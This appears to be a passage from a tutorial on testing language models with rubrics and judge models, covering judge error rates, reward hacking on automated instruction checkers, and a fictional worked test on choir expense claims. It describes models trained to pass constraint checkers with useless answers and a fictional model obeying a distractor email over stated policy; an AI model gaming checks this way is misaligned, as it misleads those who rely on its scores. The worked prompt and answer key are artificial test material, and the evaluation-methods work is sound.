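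Most of the decline is also missing from GPT-4o's marks. If the answers missed constraints at random, the program's figures imply that they met 89 percent of individual constraints when there were five and 86 percent when there were ten. GPT-4o's figures imply 96 percent in both cases.

The program's figure of 21.3 percent matches GPT-4o's own strict pass rate at ten constraints, so GPT-4o was apparently grading its own answers, which may have raised the scores it gave. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its grading prompt contained no worked examples. Newer judges should do better, but there is little reason to use one for a constraint that a program can check.

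### How many reported failures are real

A strict judge causes the opposite problem, especially when the target model is good. Let *m* be the share of criteria the model really meets, *f* the share of met criteria that the judge wrongly fails, and *g* the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly passes. The share of reported failures that are the judge's mistakes is then

$$\frac{mf}{mf + (1-m)(1-g)}$$

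If the model meets 95 percent of criteria and the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction, 68 percent of the reported failures are false, compared with only 0.6 percent of the reported passes. These errors distort the strict pass rate even more. If the judge's errors were independent, it would pass a flawless answer on all 15 criteria only 21 percent of the time.

An error rate of 5 to 10 percent is realistic for the best recent judges. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no judgments that people had also made. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, uses long research reports and even longer records of coding work. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so a judge that passes everything gets 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on the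 reports with 94.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 was best on the coding records with 89.4. Human annotators averaged 94.5 percent on the reports and 90.5 on the coding records against the final labels, though those labels came partly from the annotators themselves.

Peng and colleagues found two main types of error. Some judges accepted partial evidence, which for the gardener's letter would mean passing "early April" when the criterion says 2 April. Others added requirements that weren't in the criterion, such as failing a correct date because the letter didn't show the calculation. On the reports, the errors of the leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent, so a second judge from another company could catch many of the first one's errors.

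### Format and order

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, broke judges' accuracy down by type of criterion. They took instructions and criteria from existing benchmarks, including ComplexBench and AdvancedIF, and had models write the answers. The table shows the accuracy of four judges, in percent:

| Type of criterion | Qwen3 235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
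| Required content | 77.1 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| Limits on quantity | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Format | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| Order | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 |
| Conditions | 78.0 | 84.8 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| Role or persona | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| All types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, was weak on format and weakest of all on order. Not every judge shared these weaknesses. o3-mini did better on format than it did overall, although Pan and colleagues describe format as difficult for every judge, and gpt-oss-120b was at its best on order. In RuVerBench's research reports, 17 of the 18 judges scored at least 91.7 percent on format.

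The accuracies in the table are lower than a tester should expect on ordinary criteria, because the table covers only disputed cases. Four judge models graded whole checklists, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, leaving 3,486 verdicts. Models also supplied the reference labels, and human annotators agreed with only 85 percent of the 160 labels they checked.

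### One criterion or the whole checklist

Grading a whole checklist in one request is cheaper than sending each criterion separately, but it can change the verdicts. In Pan and colleagues' tests, when GPT-4.1 gave its reasons before the verdict, its balanced accuracy was 82.2 percent grading one criterion at a time and 70.4 percent grading the whole checklist at once. Without reasons, the figures fell to 75.5 and 63.4 percent.

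The gap between the two methods is probably smaller on ordinary criteria. The benchmark keeps only criteria on which judges disagreed when grading whole checklists, so it includes many of the cases that method gets wrong.

The grading method can still greatly affect a published score. On another benchmark, three judges graded the same model's answers. Their scores ranged from 55 to 80 percent when they graded the whole checklist at once without giving reasons, and from 62 to 74 percent when they graded each criterion separately and gave reasons.

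The length of the text being graded also seems to matter. Peng and colleagues found that grading several criteria together had small and mixed effects for research reports. For the coding records, which were about seven times as long, every judge they tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria per request, often by more than 10 points.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines how one criterion affects the verdict on another. The researchers kept the answer and the criterion fixed while adding other criteria, removing some, shuffling the list or inserting criteria from unrelated conversations. In a set of medical conversations, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict on 88.7 percent of criteria whether it judged them alone or in a full list, but all of its verdicts matched in only 36 percent of the conversations.

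In one example with a smaller model, the judge rated an answer about business ethics on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the answer a 3 for factual support when that was the only criterion. When it also had to rate comprehension and readability, its score for factual support fell to 2 and its score for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

Grading criteria separately gives more stable verdicts, but this study doesn't show that those verdicts are more accurate. The two larger judges agreed with the reference model, GPT-4.1, slightly more often when they graded criteria separately, while the two smaller ones agreed with it more often when they graded them together. All four were Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 models, so recent frontier judges may behave differently.

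Separate requests are still safer for a single-turn test, which may have only a dozen criteria. If they cost too much, the tester can grade a sample both ways and count how many verdicts change.

### Asking the judge again

A judge can give different verdicts on identical requests, for the same reasons that a target model's answers vary. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges compare fixed pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, two runs disagreed 0.13 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate was 9.7 percent on another benchmark.

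Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5 percent of the comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. Its errors largely averaged out over hundreds of prompts, so the same models stayed in its top three and top five, but a tester with only one prompt can't average out the errors.

These rates may not apply to single criteria, because the judges were choosing the better of two answers. In the interference study, judges repeated at least 98 percent of their verdicts on separate criteria. But Ayyagari didn't prevent the service from returning saved verdicts, and any it returned would have made the judges look more consistent than they were.

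Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority of several verdicts helped, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five. Majority voting improves accuracy only on criteria the judge usually gets right. If a judge is right 80 percent of the time on a criterion and its errors are independent, a majority of three verdicts is right 90 percent of the time, and a majority of five 94 percent. But if it misreads the criterion and is wrong 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 78 percent of the time.

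Requiring the verdict in a fixed format also helps. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24 percent of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable because its text was cut off at the length limit. Enforcing a format almost eliminated the problem.

### Where people disagree

Researchers usually measure judge models against people, but people also disagree with each other. RuVerBench's two groups of annotators gave the same label 90.4 percent of the time, even though Peng and colleagues had trained the hired group and removed ambiguous criteria.

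In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, agreed with one another on 81.1 percent of verdicts on average. Three judge models agreed with the analysts on 84.8 percent. The higher figure doesn't show that the models are better graders, because a grader that always gave the majority's verdict would also agree with the analysts more often than the analysts agree with one another, even when the majority was wrong.

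Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, though. When the three models weren't unanimous, the analysts weren't either in 60.2 percent of cases.

Agreement between judges is less informative, because judges can share a bias. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), judge models marked between 55.6 and 62.9 percent of criteria as met on a set where the human reference was 47.1 percent. Dropping the criteria with inconsistent marks raised the judges' agreement with people from 60.4 to 74.3 percent, but left fewer criteria to grade. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the wording of criteria made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

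### Answers that satisfy only the checker

A program can check a constraint correctly and still pass a useless answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), judge models rated answers to IFBench prompts from 1 to 10 for how well they dealt with the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker passed this reply, but the judges gave it 2.00.

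Among the frontier models in the study, those with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone, so a high score there doesn't show that a model answered the requests well.

Training can make this worse. Developers sometimes use the same kind of checker to reward a model during training, and the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. Yoon and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule, for a request *x*, constraints *c* and an answer *y*:

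$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

The checker scores only the first factor, whether the answer meets the constraints. The second factor is how likely the answer would be as a reply to the request without the constraints, and five digits alone are a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation.

Their remedy, CALIF, adds a small bonus when the answer meets at least one constraint and its likelihood falls within a normal range. The untrained model's answer with the constraints sets the bottom of the range, and its answer without them sets the top. An answer above the range gets no reward at all, because rewarding likelihood without a ceiling produced long, repetitive text. These are the averages for five configurations of small models:

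| Training | Constraint score (0 to 100) | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Checker's reward only | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF loses more than half of the gain in constraint scores, though some of that gain came from answers nobody would want. The quality ratings come from a judge model, so they have the weaknesses described above.

A tester can't retrain the target model, but can add criteria to the rubric about the request itself. A letter to the gardener that said only "2 April" would meet the 120-word limit and give the right date, so the rubric should also require the letter to acknowledge that she is giving up her plot.

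### Writing a criterion that graders can mark

Peng and colleagues removed about 6 percent of the criteria they collected because those criteria were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some depended on taste or on information the grader didn't have, and others combined several conditions. One required the "most up-to-date" information but gave no date or source to check it against.

Suppose the rubric for the gardener's letter says "The letter is accurate and up to date." A letter with the right date and last year's treasurer is partly both, so a grader can't answer yes or no. Two better criteria would be:

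- The letter gives 2 April as the date on which the notice ends.
- The name at the end of the letter is Ruth Hale, the current treasurer.

Each covers one fact that a grader can find in the letter, and an error in one doesn't affect the other. When one has to depend on the other, as with the date and the refund, the tester can separately mark failures caused by an earlier one.

A judge's "yes" should always mean that the answer did well. The criterion "The letter says how long she has been a member" describes an error, so a judge might mark it the wrong way round. "The letter makes no claim about when she joined" avoids this.

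Examples of passing and failing answers can also help. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites a study in which automatic graders tended to agree more with people when given representative examples and extra context, but less when given more complex rubrics.

### Dividing the work

Programs should check form, including word limits, forbidden words and the order of headings. For results such as the date and the refund, the grader should compare the answer with the fixed reference instead of recalculating it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap judges gave exam answers the same scores as expensive ones when they had a rubric, and that the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. Without a rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less with one another.

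Judge models, preferably two from different companies, can check criteria that require some reading (GIM uses a panel of five). A person should decide the cases on which the judges disagree. In Pan and colleagues' study, four judges matched the human label 96.6 percent of the time when they all agreed, but their majority vote matched it only 69.5 percent of the time when they disagreed. The person should also read every reported failure and a random sample of the passes, including those on which the judges agreed.

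To measure agreement, two people can mark the same sample of criteria without seeing each other's verdicts. The agreement rate can be misleading when nearly everything passes, so researchers often add Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader gave the same number of passes and failures but assigned them at random. Suppose two people mark 100 criteria. They both pass 85 and both fail seven, and each fails four that the other passes. They agree on 92 percent, but kappa is 0.59. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge model agreed with legal experts on 79.4 percent of verdicts and had almost the same kappa, 0.589, because passes and failures were more evenly balanced.

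The tester should report both figures as they stood before the graders discussed their disagreements, and how many of the judges' reported failures a person overturned.

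## One test worked from first draft to report

The gardener's letter works for small illustrations, but a complete test also needs a full prompt, control versions, a plan and a report. In the test worked through here, a model has to settle travel claims from a choir festival in Vienna. The choir, its rules and all the results are fictional.

Researchers build much larger test sets from similar material. *InsClaimBench* (2026), for example, has 1,265 motor insurance cases whose correct payouts follow from fixed rules and formulas.

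### The prompt

> Work out what the choir owes each of three members for the Vienna festival, using only the documents below. The 2026 policy, as amended, takes precedence over older policies and over emails. If the documents do not settle a total, write UNDETERMINED instead of a number.
>
> Answer with a table that has a header and one row per member. The columns are Member, Hotel, Meals and Total, in euros. Identify members by their initials only. Below the table, write a note of fewer than 80 words. For each total you can settle, give the nightly hotel limit you applied. For any you cannot, name what is missing.
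>
> **Travel policy 2025.** The choir refunds what a member spent, up to 110 euros a night for a hotel and 40 euros a day for meals.
>
> **Travel policy 2026.** This replaces the 2025 policy for all travel from 1 January 2026. The choir refunds what a member spent, up to 120 euros a night for a hotel and 40 euros a day for meals. Members must hand in a hotel receipt. A claim without one has no total until the receipt arrives.
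>
> **Amendment to the 2026 policy.** For hotel stays in Vienna that begin on or after 1 June 2026, the limit is 150 euros a night. Nothing else changes.
>
> **Email from the treasurer, 8 June 2026.** Everyone sang beautifully, and Vienna was expensive. Please pay the festival claims in full this time.
>
> **Claims**
>
> | Member | First night | Nights | Hotel per night | Days of meals | Meals per day | Hotel receipt |
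> |---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | Anna Keller | 30 May 2026 | 3 | 155 | 4 | 35 | Yes |
> | Leo Marsh | 3 June 2026 | 2 | 160 | 3 | 50 | Yes |
> | Rosa Stein | 4 June 2026 | 2 | 170 | 3 | 30 | No |

The 2025 policy and the email are the distractors. The amendment isn't one, because Leo Marsh's refund depends on it.

Some evidence suggests that conflicting versions of a rule cause errors. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs documents, which later documents often amend. Even with the right documents in the prompt, the best model averaged only 68.5 percent. When the prompt also stated a wrong version of the rule, no model scored above 27.6 percent. The scoring was strict, requiring the right dates as well as the right meaning. The choir prompt should be easier because it states which document takes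 precedence.

Labelling a rule as replaced doesn't remove its influence either. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), hiding a replaced statement reduced eight models' support for the value it gave by a little under half as much as hiding a current statement did.

In the first draft of the prompt, the receipt rule stopped after "Members must hand in a hotel receipt". A careful reader could reasonably refund Rosa Stein's meals and leave out the hotel, or decline to settle the claim at all, so her row had no single right answer.

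Published benchmarks contain flaws like this too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. In one of them, two records showed the model identical text, but the reference answer was "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other. The choir's policy avoids this with an extra sentence about what happens when a receipt is missing. Similarly, the prompt in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) defines the dates on which each set of rules applies and has a separate code for a missing detail.

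The first draft also asked for "a three-row table", which left it unclear whether the header counted as a row.

### The reference answer

If a member stayed *n* nights at a price of *h* and claims *d* days of meals at *m* a day, the refund is

$$n \cdot \min(h, H) + d \cdot \min(m, 40)$$

The hotel limit *H* is 150 if the stay began on or after 1 June and 120 otherwise.

- A.K.'s stay began on 30 May, so she gets 3 × 120 + 4 × 35 = 500 euros.
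- L.M.'s stay began on 3 June, so he gets 2 × 150 + 3 × 40 = 420 euros.
- R.S. has no hotel receipt, so her total is UNDETERMINED.

The tester should work this out by hand, even if a program will calculate the answers for a larger set. In one tax benchmark, Xiao and Cai found that the reference program had left out an instruction to replace negative results with zero. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

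A complete answer could look like this:

| Member | Hotel | Meals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.K. | 360 | 140 | 500 |
| L.M. | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| R.S. | UNDETERMINED | 90 | UNDETERMINED |

The note could be: "The hotel limit was 120 euros a night for A.K. and 150 for L.M. R.S.'s hotel receipt is missing." That is well under 80 words. In R.S.'s row, the rubric covers only the total, because 90 and UNDETERMINED are both defensible entries for meals.

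### What each wrong total would mean

The amounts are chosen so that the most likely mistakes lead to different totals:

| What the model did | A.K. | L.M. |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 500 | 420 |
| Applied the June limit to every stay | 590 | 420 |
| Applied the June limit to each night from 1 June | 530 | 420 |
| Ignored the amendment | 500 | 360 |
| Used the 2025 policy | 470 | 340 |
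| Paid in full, as the treasurer asked | 605 | 470 |
| Paid 40 euros a day for meals regardless of cost | 520 | 420 |

Both rows are necessary because a model that ignores the amendment still gets A.K.'s total right, and one that applies it too widely still gets L.M.'s right. In A.K.'s row, 470 suggests that the model used the old policy, but in L.M.'s row it suggests that the model followed the email.

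Any number the model gives for R.S. is wrong. A total of 390 would mean it overlooked the missing receipt, 430 would mean it paid her in full, and 90 would mean it refunded only her meals.

The tester should also check whether any combination of mistakes leads to the correct total. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied about 21,000 student answers to 15 maths questions. In 343 cases, the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, and 71 percent of these came from two questions. One was (−8) − (−5), where a student can subtract 5 from 8, add a minus sign because the numbers are negative, and get −3. They advise question writers to look for such coincidences and change the numbers.

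Two errors can cancel out in L.M.'s row. If a model counts his hotel bill in full but only two days of meals at 50 euros, it gets 320 + 100 = 420. Xiao and Cai found a similar case in a benchmark's reference program, which counted a dependent twice but left out the taxpayer. Raising L.M.'s hotel price to 165 euros would remove this coincidence, but the separate columns for hotel and meals also catch others the tester hasn't thought of.

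### The criteria

The last column shows which earlier results each criterion depends on.

| | Criterion | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The note gives 120 euros as A.K.'s hotel limit | – |
| 2 | A.K.'s hotel amount is 360 | 1 |
| 3 | A.K.'s meals amount is 140 | – |
| 4 | A.K.'s total is 500 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | The note gives 150 euros as L.M.'s hotel limit | – |
| 6 | L.M.'s hotel amount is 300 | 5 |
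| 7 | L.M.'s meals amount is 120 | – |
| 8 | L.M.'s total is 420 | 6, 7 |
| 9 | R.S.'s total is UNDETERMINED | – |
| 10 | The note names the missing hotel receipt | – |
| 11 | The table has the four required columns and three rows below the header | – |
| 12 | The answer identifies members by their initials and contains no full names | – |
| 13 | The note has fewer than 80 words | – |

A model that applies the June limit to A.K. fails criteria 1, 2 and 4 because of that one error. A program can check every criterion except 1, 5 and 10, which need a reader.

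The tester should try the scoring program on a few handwritten answers before using it. Xiao and Cai describe a scorer that deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million and rejected the answer. After they fixed this and a second flaw, the number of accepted answers for each of three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. A scorer with the same bug would read "500.00" as 50,000.

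Some of the handwritten answers should be wrong. Another benchmark's checker tested for the right totals but gave full credit to replies that had the wrong decision on whether the budget was sufficient. The choir's scorer should fail an answer that has UNDETERMINED in the note but 390 in R.S.'s row.

### The control versions

The correct refunds are the same in every version.

| Version | What changes |
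|---|---|
| Relevant passages only | The 2025 policy and the email are gone |
| Neutral filler | An old policy on lending sheet music and an email about costumes, each as long as the original, replace them |
| No format rules | The prompt asks for each member's hotel amount, meals amount and total, with no rules about the table, initials or note |
| Paraphrase 1 | The request begins "Calculate the refund due to each of three members for the Vienna festival" |
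| Paraphrase 2 | The request begins "How much should the choir pay back to each of three members for the Vienna festival?" |

The amendment has to stay in the short version. Without it, L.M.'s correct refund would be 360 euros, and the tester would be comparing two different tasks.

The filler follows the design of *MUDDLE*, which drew each question's unrelated documents from the similar documents collected for other questions, so that the two kinds were alike in length and origin. GPT-5 mini's results with the two kinds differed by only 3 to 4 percentage points over 270 questions. A few runs of one prompt can't detect an effect that small, so comparing the choir prompt with its control versions can reveal only large effects.

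A strong model may score about the same on the version without format rules. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on the same problems with and without a required format, such as JSON or Markdown. Qwen3 32B lost an average of 5.8 percentage points on reasoning problems when the prompt asked for a format, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a study that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 80-word limit could still affect scores, because it leaves little room for working.

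### What the pattern of results would show

In this table, "passes" means the model gets the refunds right in nearly all runs of a version, and "fails" means it often gets them wrong.

| Full prompt | Relevant passages only | Neutral filler | No format rules | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | The old policy or the email misled the model |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Extra text causes errors whatever its content |
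| Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | The format rules interfere or leave no room for working |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The model misreads a rule or miscalculates, and the wrong totals should show which |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | The full task is near the model's limit, so any simplification helps |

The paraphrases test the wording, which is probably part of the problem if the model fails the original and passes both of them.

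A control version that does worse than the full prompt may contain a mistake. For example, if L.M. keeps getting 360 euros in the short version, the tester should check whether the amendment is still there.

*AuDiR* (2026) uses a similar method on questions about sound recordings, labelling each failure by the first kind of help that fixes it. Of 201 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 59 correctly without help, 20 more when given the relevant rule, and the other 122 when given the information it should have heard. The paper describes these labels as summaries of how the model responded to help, and they don't prove what went wrong inside it.

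The order of the controls also matters if a tester stops at the first version that helps. That tester would blame the distractors in both the first and last rows of the table, so it is better to run every version.

### The plan

The tester should write down the plan before running any model on the prompt:

- **Human trial:** two people who haven't seen the reference answer do the task without AI. If either reaches a different answer and can defend it from the documents, the tester revises the prompt and repeats the trial with new people.
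- **Refusal check:** the tester sends each version to the model once and looks only at whether it refuses. If it does, the task moves to another subject. During the main runs, refusals go on a separate line.
- **Runs:** the model gets each of the six versions ten times, in mixed order on one day, with default settings and no tools. All 60 answers count, whatever they contain.
- **Main result:** the number of runs of the full prompt that meet all 13 criteria.
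- **Rule for the controls:** a control version counts as fixing the failure if the model gets all the refunds right in at least five more of its ten runs than with the full prompt. If two versions were equally difficult, this would happen by chance at most about 2 percent of the time.

The human trial would probably have exposed the flaw in the first draft, because one person might well have given R.S. 90 euros while the other wrote UNDETERMINED. Two participants are too few to estimate how well people do in general, but they can show whether a prompt is ambiguous.

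Several recent studies fix their plans this way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, predictions and pass criteria in a file before collecting data, and ran each test five times per model. The researchers didn't edit the file if they found a flaw later. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, sends each item three times and counts it as refused if the model refuses at least twice. It repeats the whole test and counts a finding as supported only if it appears both times.

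*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol in March 2026 and then applied it to six models released later, so the test couldn't have been adjusted to suit those models' answers.

The tester should also keep every draft. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network on AI evaluation, recommends recording what changed in each revision, why, and how it affected the results.

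### The results

Suppose two volunteers meet all 13 criteria with the final prompt, and the tester then runs it on a fictional Model A, which never refuses. The table shows how often each result occurred in ten runs of each version.

| Version | All criteria met | A.K. and L.M. paid in full | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Relevant passages only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral filler | 10 | 0 | 0 |
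| No format rules | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 (a note of 84 words) |
| Paraphrase 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The version without format rules has only the seven criteria for the amounts, so the fairest way to compare the two versions is by whether the refunds were right. They were right in four runs of the full prompt and five runs without the format rules, a difference that could easily be chance.

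This is the first pattern in the earlier table. The control versions show that the old policy, the email, or both caused the failures, and the wrong totals, 605 and 470, suggest it was the email. A version with the old policy but not the email would test this directly.

R.S.'s total was UNDETERMINED in every run, so 60 percent of the totals were right even with the full prompt. That figure flatters the model, because it could get R.S. right without reading anything. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, corrects for this with the ratio

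$$\frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{relevant}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

where the three scores come from the full prompt, a prompt with no documents, and one with only the relevant passages. A model with no documents would presumably write UNDETERMINED three times and get one total right. The ratio is then (0.6 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.4. In other words, the full prompt gave the model only 40 percent of the improvement that the relevant passages made possible. Xia warns that such a ratio describes a model's behaviour and doesn't identify the process behind it.

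### Two reports on the same runs

The left column is a report that these results support, and the right column is an overclaiming version.

| Supported report | Overclaiming report |
|---|---|
| On 6 October 2026, Model A received one invented expenses task through its developer's API, with default settings and no tools. Every answer came back under the model name requested. | We tested Model A on real-world business documents. |
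| It met all 13 criteria in 4 of 10 runs. In the other six, it paid two claims in full, as an email asked, although the prompt ranked the policy above emails. | Model A gets expenses wrong 60 percent of the time. |
| It passed all 20 runs of the two versions without the old policy and the email. The wrong totals point to the email, but no version removed the email alone. | Model A ignores company policy whenever an email tells it to. |
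| Removing the format rules or rewording the request in two ways made no clear difference. | The error occurs however you phrase the request. |
| The model refused none of the 60 prompts. Two volunteers met every criterion without AI. The tester revised the prompt once, before running any model on it. | Any human would get this right. |
| Ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of 31 to 83 percent on this prompt. They don't show how often Model A fails on other tasks. | Companies should switch to a more reliable model. |

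The date in the supported report matters because, according to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), providers publish dates for shutting down a model or redirecting its name, but not for changes to a version still in service.

The overclaiming report is right that Model A failed six of ten runs, and probably right that the email was the cause. But "60 percent of the time" applies the result of one deliberately difficult prompt to all expenses, and "whenever" is false even for this prompt, since the model followed the policy in four of the ten runs. The advice to switch has no support, because no other model received the prompt.
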